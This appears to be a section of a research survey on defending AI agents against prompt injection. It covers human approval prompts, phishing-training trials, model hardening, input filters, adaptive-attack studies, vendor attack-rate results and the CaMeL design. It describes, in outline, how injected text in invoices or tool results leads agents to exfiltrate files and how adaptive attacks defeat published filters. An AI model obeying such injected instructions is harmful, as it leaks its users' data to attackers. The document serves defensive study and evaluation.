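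Some participants also had more reason to be suspicious than others. Yan's participants had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, some of them nearly identical to the unwanted actions that followed, such as buying an extra or reading private messages. Anthropic's testers had no such hint, and neither did the participants in HAT-Lab, who also missed most attacks. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had only the requests to judge, whereas each prompt interrupted Anthropic's testers during a coding task.

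The evidence available to the person deciding also matters, and is the only factor here that researchers varied on its own. Results differed by about 31 points between the shortest prompt and the best-organised one. No one has tested the best-organised prompt on busy people who meet an attack once in a thousand requests, whose position is closer to the clerk's.

Hossain and colleagues propose asking the person only when the monitor cannot decide, and telling them what evidence is missing. This would reduce the number of prompts and give users a question they might be able to answer. It would not guarantee a careful answer, since Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unwanted actions that a model had singled out for them.

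## Phishing training and browser warnings: what earlier attempts to make users the defence achieved

Employers were asking staff to spot deception long before AI agents existed. In phishing, an attacker sends an email that seems to come from a trustworthy sender, hoping the recipient will click a link, type in a password or open a malicious file. Many organisations use embedded training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the mistake. Researchers have tested this training on thousands of employees doing their normal jobs, whereas the experiments on agents mostly used invented tasks.

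### Two field trials of training

One of the largest trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees through eight monthly phishing simulations in 2023. The centre randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups saw a training page after a click. The page was either static or an interactive exercise with questions, and its advice was either general or specific to the email they had clicked on. The control group saw only an error message.

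Across the ten emails in the trial, the trained groups clicked about 12 per cent of the time and the control group about 14 per cent, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of email had a far larger effect on click rates. A request to reset an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while a notice about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent.

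Employees had little chance to learn from the training. Only those who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw it, so a typical simulation reached about one employee in ten. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. The completion rate was about as low for first sessions as for later ones, so boredom with repeated training does not explain it. Employees who avoided one email could still click on a later one, and after eight months 56 per cent had clicked at least once.

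People who had finished an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail later simulations than people who had received one but not finished it. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence that the training itself helped. If careful people were simply more likely to finish, those who finished a static page should have improved too, but they showed no such improvement. However, finishing an interactive session meant answering every question, while finishing a static page only meant reaching a button at the bottom, so the people who finished interactive sessions may have been more careful to begin with.

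Compulsory training seemed to do no better. All full-time staff had to take a security course every year, and those who had taken it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

In an earlier trial, training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of them would see a voluntary training page if they fell for one. Separately, a third saw a short warning above each simulated email, a third saw a longer one listing reasons for suspicion, and a third saw none. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password.

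| What employees received | Share of employees | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training page | Half | 3,087 | 2,155 |
| Training page after a mistake | Half | 3,593 | 2,730 |
| No warning | A third | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short warning | A third | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed warning | A third | 1,289 | 893 |

Employees in the training half took 27 per cent more dangerous actions than the others, perhaps partly because the training falsely reassured them. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this evidence is only suggestive, but some HAT-Lab participants also became more trusting after a warning that had failed to help them.

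*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up from the same research group, also identified training as a possible source of overconfidence. Ho and colleagues report that training helped slightly in that study, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for future failures. The useful part of training may therefore be the reminder that phishing exists.

Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures, such as a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine site. This can protect people who have already clicked a phishing link, much as a system-level control can protect the user of a deceived agent.

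### Reports from staff

Lain and colleagues had better results when the company added a button to its email program that let staff report suspicious emails. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. They estimate from these figures that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

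The button also worked on real attacks. In the last five months of the trial, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Reports were correct 68 per cent of the time, but an automatic system checked them first and left IT staff only about 1.5 emails a day to examine. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months, and employees who learned that they had correctly identified an attack later reported more.

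Reporting can succeed where individual vigilance fails because it needs only one alert person. If each of *n* recipients independently reports an attack with probability *r*, the probability of at least one report is

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup>.

If each of 100 recipients independently has an 8 per cent chance of reporting a phishing email, the chance that at least one of them reports it is more than 99.9 per cent. A report may come too late for the first victims, but it gives the organisation a chance to protect everyone else.

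### Warnings that people obeyed

Warnings were the most successful measure in the same trial, cutting dangerous actions by two-thirds or more. Detailed warnings did not work significantly better than short ones. However, the company put warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so there were no false alarms, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Lain and colleagues call for further trials that also put warnings on legitimate emails that look suspicious.

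In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings. Users continued past only 9 to 23 per cent of warnings about suspected phishing or malware sites. For SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify a site's identity, the figure was 33 per cent in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome.

In earlier laboratory studies, more than half of participants usually continued past SSL warnings, and 90 per cent or more continued past some older ones. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the difference to better warnings and part to the laboratory setting. In one of the earlier studies, 46 per cent of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The test setting may also have affected the results of Anthropic's study of approval prompts.

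Several features seem to have made a difference:

- **Interruption.** In a laboratory study of 60 people that Akhawe and Felt review, phishing sites fooled 90 per cent of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer. They fooled 45 per cent of those who saw a version that interrupted them, and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.
- **Accuracy.** Browsers took their phishing and malware warnings from a Google list with very few errors. SSL warnings often resulted from a harmless mistake by a site's owner.
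- **Frequency.** Chrome users dismissed the most common SSL error faster and more often than rarer ones. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember a user's decision.
- **The position of the explanation.** Chrome named the specific problem in the main text, and people's decisions varied with it. Firefox left it for a second dialog, where the type of problem made little difference. Hardly anyone opened links to further information.

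Extra clicks did little to deter users. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make the safe choice more visually prominent than the unsafe one. Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* reports that the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37 to 62 per cent. Google's researchers also wanted the warning to help people understand the danger, but it did not. People can therefore act more safely without understanding more, provided the software recommends the right choice.

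It is harder for an agent's approval prompt to steer users to a safe choice than it is for a browser warning. Someone who turns back from a website can usually go elsewhere, but an accounts clerk who always chooses the recommended safe option may never finish the invoices. The phishing and malware warnings also relied on a list of sites that Google had already identified as dangerous. Attackers can word a new injection for every invoice, so a product maker cannot rely on a list of known injections.

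### When ignoring advice makes sense

People who ignore a warning may have good reasons. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If the advice lowers a person's yearly probability of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, and an attack causes harm *H*, the advice is worth following only if

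cost of following the advice < Δ*p* × *H*.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described an attack that hits 1 per cent of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. Even advice that prevented every attack would have to take each user less than one second a day, or users would lose more time to the advice than to the attack. He applied the same reasoning to phishing, using an estimate of $60 million in annual American losses. Shared among 180 million adults online, that is 33 cents each, or about 2.6 minutes of work at the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most victims, which further reduced the benefit to users. Herley found no evidence that an SSL warning had ever saved anybody from harm. If he was right, many of the Chrome users who dismissed these warnings were being reasonable.

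His $60 million phishing estimate covers what criminals took while many people were already being careful, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone stopped. The average also understates the risk to people with much more to lose, such as a clerk who handles a company's payments. And some harms, such as the leak of a medical record, can't be reversed the way a bank can refund stolen money.

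The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. Suppose the clerk answers 100 prompts a day, spends ten seconds on each and works 220 days a year:

10 × 100 × 220 = 220,000 seconds, or about 61 hours.

If an hour of the clerk's time costs the employer $40, the prompts cost about $2,440 a year. Let *p* be the probability that an attack reaches a prompt during the year, and *r* the probability that the clerk refuses it. The prompts pay for themselves as a defence against attacks only if

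*p* × *r* × *H* > $2,440.

If *p* is 1 per cent and the clerk refuses 13.6 per cent of attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, *H* has to exceed about $1.8 million. Even if the clerk refused every attack, *H* would have to exceed $244,000.

The result changes considerably if the software asks only about emails that would take files out of the company, on average once a day. Suppose the clerk spends 33 seconds on each request and refuses 76 per cent of the malicious ones, as people did with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. The yearly cost falls to about two hours, or $81, and the prompts pay for themselves if an attack would cost more than about $11,000. The wage and the probability of attack are invented, and the calculation leaves out the agent's own mistakes that a prompt might catch and the legitimate requests a clerk might refuse. But it shows why an employer might prefer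 a few careful decisions to thousands of quick ones. Automatically blocking something nobody needs, such as an upload to a stranger's account, takes none of the clerk's time.

### How much carries over to agents

Phishing training teaches people to doubt a message they are reading. In a prompt injection, the agent's model reads the message, and the user may never see it, as with EchoLeak or the pale sentence in the clerk's invoice. Teaching the clerk to recognise suspicious sentences would not help.

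Even when the message is visible, the signs of deception change. Herley describes how advice about web addresses grew more complicated as phishers moved from bare numbers to misspelt names, and then to addresses that contained a company's real name in the wrong place. With an agent, the only visible sign may be something it does or produces, such as a summary with the wrong bank account number. The clerk could learn to compare every account number with the company's own records before paying. This would catch some injections without the clerk having to recognise them, as well as a fraudulent invoice that no agent had touched.

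Another difference is that a phishing email needs its victim to act, and caution at that moment could stop the attack, whereas an agent can send the data itself while its user is working on something else. Embedded training also depends on the user having made a mistake. An employee who clicked on a bad link can resolve to check the next one, but the clerk only asked for a summary of some invoices, which is what the agent is for.

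A simulated injection, like those in HAT-Lab, could still show staff what an attack can do, but a trial of this training would need an untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues found that one phishing email fooled 2 per cent of people and another fooled 31 per cent, so if a company happened to use an easier test after the training, the training would appear to work even if it had no effect.

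Reporting carries over better, at least for attacks that leave a visible trace. In HAT-Lab, people with the weakest warning identified only 2.7 per cent of attacks. If 100 users encountered the same attack and each had that chance of identifying and reporting it, the probability of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. The product maker could then search for the same text in material that other customers' agents had read, much as Lain and colleagues searched for similar emails. Reporting would not help with an attack like EchoLeak, which gave users almost nothing to report, or with an injection written for a single clerk. The product maker also has to act on the reports. Anthropic at first did not act when Rehberger reported the gap in its allowlist.

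Users can also decide what to connect to an agent. They make this choice before an attack, without interrupting a task, and it limits the loss even if nobody notices the injection. Training people to make this choice might do more good than training them to spot attacks, but they may need firm recommendations. When Yan's participants could forbid an assistant to open private information, most of them told it to ask first. An employer can make the choice once for all its staff by giving the agent an account that cannot open the payroll.

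## Training models and filtering inputs: what low attack rates do and do not show

Model developers can train a model to ignore commands in the material it processes, and product makers can filter that material before the model reads it. Both defences aim to stop an injection before there is anything for the user to notice. Both have improved a great deal since 2025, and Anthropic now reports an attack success rate of zero in some tests.

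### Training a model to rank its sources

The developer first ranks the sources of instructions, usually with the system prompt at the top, then the user, then text from tools. The developer then collects many examples in which an instruction from a lower source conflicts with one from a higher source. For example, a user asks for a summary of an invoice, but the invoice contains an instruction to email some files. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and penalises it for trying to email the files. Other examples contain no conflict, so that the model does not learn to refuse ordinary work.

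StruQ, short for "structured queries", applies this idea to a simpler case with only two sources. Its name recalls the parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection. The software puts the user's request in one slot and outside text in another, with reserved markers around each, and strips imitations of those markers from the outside text. The markers mean nothing to an untrained model, so the developer trains it on examples with a command planted in the data slot. The correct answer is the one the model should have given without the command. For a request *u*, data *d* and a planted command *c*, the aim is

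output(*u*, *d* + *c*) ≈ output(*u*, *d*).

SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on two answers to each example, one that carries out the user's instruction *u* and one that obeys the injected command *c*. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second, so the model learns which answers to avoid as well as which to imitate.

A model trained with StruQ or SecAlign is less likely to obey text in the data slot, but it still can, so training does not give the guarantee that a parameterised query does. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) suspect in *AgentSys* that more capable models are more vulnerable to injection, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's. Results from 2026 don't support this for the leading commercial models, which have become both more capable and harder to deceive.

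The model also has to ignore the same command many times, because the software reruns the model on the whole input after every step. Wen and colleagues measured the effect in an agent without defences. In tasks that took four steps, the attack succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when the command arrived in the first tool result, 15.4 per cent in the second, 5.9 per cent in the third and 0 per cent in the fourth. A late command also leaves the agent fewer steps to carry it out. An injection in the first of the clerk's forty invoices is therefore probably more dangerous than one in the last.

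### What an input filter can catch

An input filter gives each piece of outside text *x* a score *s*(*x*) for how much it resembles an injection, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. It can make two kinds of error:

miss rate = P(*s*(*x*) < *τ* | attack)

false-alarm rate = P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* | harmless text).

Lowering *τ* reduces misses but increases false alarms. The clerk's fraudulent invoice is hard to separate from the genuine ones because genuine suppliers are also outsiders who may give the reader instructions, such as to update an address or confirm a payment by email. A filter that flagged 5 per cent of harmless documents would hold up about two of forty genuine invoices, and might still let the fraudulent one through.

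The product maker also has to decide what happens to flagged text. The software can reject the whole document, cut out the suspicious passage or, as in Anthropic's auto mode, add a warning for the model. Cutting out the passage leaves the rest of the invoice usable, but if the payment terms were flagged by mistake, the clerk could receive a summary without them and not know anything was missing.

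Many filters are small language models trained on harmless text and known injections. They work best on attacks that resemble those injections, and an attacker can write something new.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations released *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested with a fixed set of old attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues revised their attacks according to how each defence responded, and also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

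| Defence against injection | How it works | Result of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source in the prompt | Over 95% succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Over 95% succeeded |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% succeeded |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% succeeded |
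| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76% succeeded, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Only 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded against Meta SecAlign. As few as 1 per cent succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A company that relied on those tests would have thought it had nearly solved the problem.

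Human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selection of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business instructions, so a filter could have caught them only by raising many more false alarms. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

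These attackers had advantages that a fraudster with a fake invoice would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters they received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. But the fraudster could buy the same product and practise on it, as security researchers do. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so an employer can't use their results to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. The results do show that a low success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence about new ones.

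### Progress since October 2025

Nasr and colleagues pointed to earlier research on image recognition, in which training on a fixed set of attacks soon failed, but models became more robust when researchers kept generating new attacks against them as they learned. OpenAI now does something similar in training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of the company's flagship model, credits this approach with making Astra its most robust model against injection so far.

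Detection has advanced too. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on the activations of eight open models as they processed tool results. The best probes had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. AUROC is the probability that a random step with an injection scores higher than a random step without one, so guessing would give 0.5.

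An injection could often be detected in the activations even when the agent went on to obey it. Dong and colleagues used this to build a defence in which a high probe score makes the software insert a short passage of reasoning about injections before the model chooses its next action. In difficult tests, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6 per cent to zero on one model and from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent on another. The finding that injections can be detected this way is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that models confuse the sources of text, because a model's activations can contain signs that something is wrong with a document even if they misrepresent who wrote it.

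The probes also had an AUROC of at least 0.956 against two kinds of adaptive attack. One was optimised only to deceive the agent, and the other only added a sentence asking the model not to represent the danger internally. Neither used the probe's score to find text that would evade it, as Nasr and colleagues did against the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the result does not show that the probes would withstand that method. A high AUROC also does not show how many harmless steps a product would have to interrupt to catch nearly every attack.

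### Attack rates in the companies' own reports

AI companies publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. Several now use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and report how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the comparison from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. OpenAI gave its own results for Astra in September.

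| Model | Success within 15 attempts, reported by Anthropic | Success within 15 attempts, reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different rate in each column, so the two companies probably used different selections of attacks or different settings. Astra's 8.5 per cent therefore isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent. Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8, and Astra on GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

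OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent before, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. On the Gray Swan benchmark it fell to about a third. The measures differ, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them internally, so the internal tests may be easier for Astra than an outsider's attacks. OpenAI reports 99.99 per cent for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system prompt. That figure does not apply to the clerk, because the attack on it arrives in the invoice. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a similar gap for the previous generation, with low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools.

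OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks collected in advance, so it does not test what someone could achieve by tailoring attacks to Astra. Results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that tailoring can make a large difference. On the benchmark, 0.5 per cent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that when Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool targeted the model in a coding environment, 7.03 per cent of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Some of that difference may come from the setting, because VentureBeat found that attack success rates against Opus 4.8 varied by an order of magnitude between coding, browsing and other uses.

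Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The rate for the weaker Sonnet 4.5 fell from 13.8 to 1.9 per cent with the improved safeguards, which was lower than the rate for Opus 4.5 without them. An employer who compares products only by their underlying models could easily choose the less secure one.

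### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare two coding agents, its own Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs used the versions available on 17 July 2026 and prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It tried each scenario ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

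None of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. With permission checks off, an average of 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode, where a second model checks certain commands, and 19.03 per cent in Full Access mode. Anthropic published these results in August, in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

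The results are probably better evidence about Claude than about auto mode. If the 0.09 per cent covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, another 2,160 independent attempts would produce no successes about one time in seven by chance. The test therefore can't show that auto mode prevented anything. It gives better evidence for OpenAI's Auto-review, which was associated with a fall in successes from about 137 to 42.

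Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Anthropic stresses that the attacks were therefore new to every model tested. But this also means that nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode, so the result is not an answer to Nasr and colleagues. It's hard to know whether using Opus 4.7 favoured Anthropic or its rivals. Attacks developed on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a rival's model, or Anthropic might already have corrected Opus 4.7's weaknesses when training those successors.

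The comparison with Codex has other limits. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. This could affect the comparison because OpenAI's models had higher attack rates on browser tasks. Anthropic also noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which might change the results. Astra, released in September, has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship.

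Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He was especially doubtful about documents that tell a coding agent to install a malicious package as part of an ordinary setup. Xiang and colleagues consider such cases inherently ambiguous because people often follow online instructions without checking them. Later in August, Willison (2026) described an attack by Rehberger on Opus 5 in auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80 per cent of the time. Claude ran harmful code without recognising it but followed no malicious instruction, so the attack was not a classic prompt injection. Trajectory Labs' finding of zero would not have covered it, although the distinction would matter little to the computer's owner.

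### How much zero successes can show

A test with no successes is compatible with a success rate above zero. The usual way to express this is to find the highest rate *p* at which *n* independent attempts would still all fail 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The upper 95 per cent bound on the attack success rate lies between about 0.4 per cent (one success in 240 attempts) and about 4 per cent (one in 25). The lower figure assumes that all 720 attempts were independent. But Trajectory Labs tried each scenario ten times, and a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again. The higher figure assumes that the ten attempts always had the same outcome, which would leave only 72 independent results.

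The same calculation applies to browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent result, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent.

Even these bounds assume that the test attacks and future attacks are random samples from the same collection, but an attacker does not choose at random. Meta SecAlign's 2 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo was a sound measurement of how it handled those attacks, but 96 per cent of adaptive attacks against it succeeded.

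### How a small rate adds up

Even if each attack is unlikely to succeed, the probability that at least one succeeds can be high over many attempts. If each hostile document has a probability *p* of deceiving the agent, the probability of at least one success in *n* documents is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. With *p* = 0.1 per cent, close to what Trajectory Labs measured for Claude without auto mode, the probability over 1,000 hostile documents is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

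The formula treats each encounter as independent, so it exaggerates what one attacker can gain by repeating similar attempts. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and 100 attempts 63 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. Evidently, almost all attacks failed in some scenarios, while in others they succeeded quickly. The formula is a better guide for 1,000 unrelated documents from different attackers.

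How much this matters depends on whose losses are counted. If the clerk's employer receives 20 hostile invoices a year, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 2 per cent, which many small companies would accept. If a product has a million users and each meets one hostile document a year, the product maker should expect about 1,000 successful attacks. The clerk's employer will probably never see a successful attack, so it will learn little from its own experience about how secure the agent is. The product maker is much better placed to learn from the attacks and fix their causes.

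### Tolerable risk or a guarantee

Some people at Anthropic think hardening has nearly solved the problem. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the August announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". According to the announcement, however, auto mode relies on classification and "does not eliminate risk". The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

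A company can justify using an agent without a complete solution to prompt injection. Companies already accept some losses from phishing and invoice fraud, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 attacks may be more reliable than the employee it helps. Each reduction in the rate also means attackers need more attempts for each success, which will drive some criminals towards easier targets. On this view, steadily improving defences can make the risk tolerable, just as spam filters made email tolerable.

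Willison wants a boundary that holds even when the model fails. In response to the Trajectory Labs result, he resolved to find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Nasr and colleagues hold defences to a similar standard. They think users shouldn't treat a defence as secure in the way good encryption is if a few days of computing on ordinary hardware can break it.

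Much of the disagreement depends on how successes are distributed across attacks. A success rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every hostile text works once in 1,000 attempts, or that one text in 1,000 works every time. In the first case, an attacker gains little from any single email. In the second, an attacker who finds the right text can send it to every user of the product and succeed each time, despite the low average. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest something between the two. Spam filtering has the same problem, but a spam message that gets through usually still has to persuade a person, while an injection can make the agent act at once with the permissions it already has.

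A fixed rule can fail too, as Cowork's allowlist did when it permitted uploads to a stranger's account. But Anthropic could identify that mistake and block such uploads by checking the credential, whereas nobody can inspect a trained model and confirm that no prompt injection will still succeed. A rule is therefore the better defence against an action the clerk never needs, such as sending the payroll to an outside address, and the employer has little reason to accept even a 0.1 per cent risk.

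Hardening is still necessary to prevent harm that crosses no boundary. For example, an injected sentence could put the wrong bank account number in the clerk's summary. A limit on emails would not prevent that, but a model that ignored the sentence would.

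## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

A rule outside the model can protect the clerk's files only if somebody knows in advance what the agent will need to send, and to whom. CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") works much of this out from the user's request. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented the design in a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assumed that outside text may deceive any model that reads it, so in CaMeL the model that reads it cannot take actions.

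### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, so the privileged model can have "email summary 1" displayed without reading it.

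Willison's (2025) *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this arrangement. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, who has changed a value that the plan uses but not the plan itself.

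CaMeL therefore tracks values as well as separating the models. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. It works from the request and the descriptions of the tools, before any software has opened a file.
2. Where the plan needs something from outside text, the quarantined model reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or an email address.
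3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches tags ("capabilities") to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy can allow the call, block it or have the software ask the user.

### The clerk's invoices in CaMeL

The clerk asks for a summary of this month's supplier invoices, with what is due and when. The privileged model might write this program:

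```
rows = []
for file in list_files("invoices/this_month"):
    text = read_file(file)
    row = ask_quarantined_model("Find supplier, amount, due date", text)
    rows.append(row)
show_to_user(rows)
```

When the program reaches the seventh invoice, the quarantined model reads the grey sentence and may well follow it. But the model has no email tool, so the worst it can do is return a false row. The theft fails because the program was planned before the agent opened the invoice. It contains no line that sends an email, and nothing in the invoice can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls can only follow a plan made from trusted information.

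Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to email the list to the company's auditor, whose address is in a letter in the folder. The plan now has to include an email, and a forged letter could supply the fraudster's address. Planning cannot stop this theft, but the tags can. If the interpreter computes a value from other values, the new value keeps the sources of them all, so the address still counts as coming from the letter after the quarantined model has extracted it. A policy for sending message *m* to recipient *r* could be

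π(*e*) = 1 if *r* ∈ *K* and *r* ∈ *R*(*m*), and 0 otherwise,

where *K* is the set of trusted recipients and *R*(*m*) is the set of people who may read everything in the message. The fraudster's address is not in *K*, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the clerk about it.

Security engineers call this approach information-flow control. They label data by how secret or how trustworthy it is, and software enforces rules about where data with each label may go. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks files this way too, but it lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, whereas CaMeL fixes the plan first.

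The separation could also help with privacy. Reading an invoice is easier than planning, so the quarantined model might be small enough to run on the clerk's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then never receive the invoices.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a bank account, the chat service Slack and a travel booking service. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. There are 949 attack cases, each of which pairs a task with a goal from the same setting and hides the injection in something the agent reads. Researchers usually report the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Both are needed because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

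In the version of the paper that Willison quoted in April 2025, the DeepMind researchers claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by others support the claim for security but not for usefulness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on every AgentDojo setting except the office workspace, with 57 tasks and 389 attack cases. The attacker was an adaptive model that wrote six new versions of each injection, and its only feedback was whether earlier versions had succeeded.

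| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, no defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
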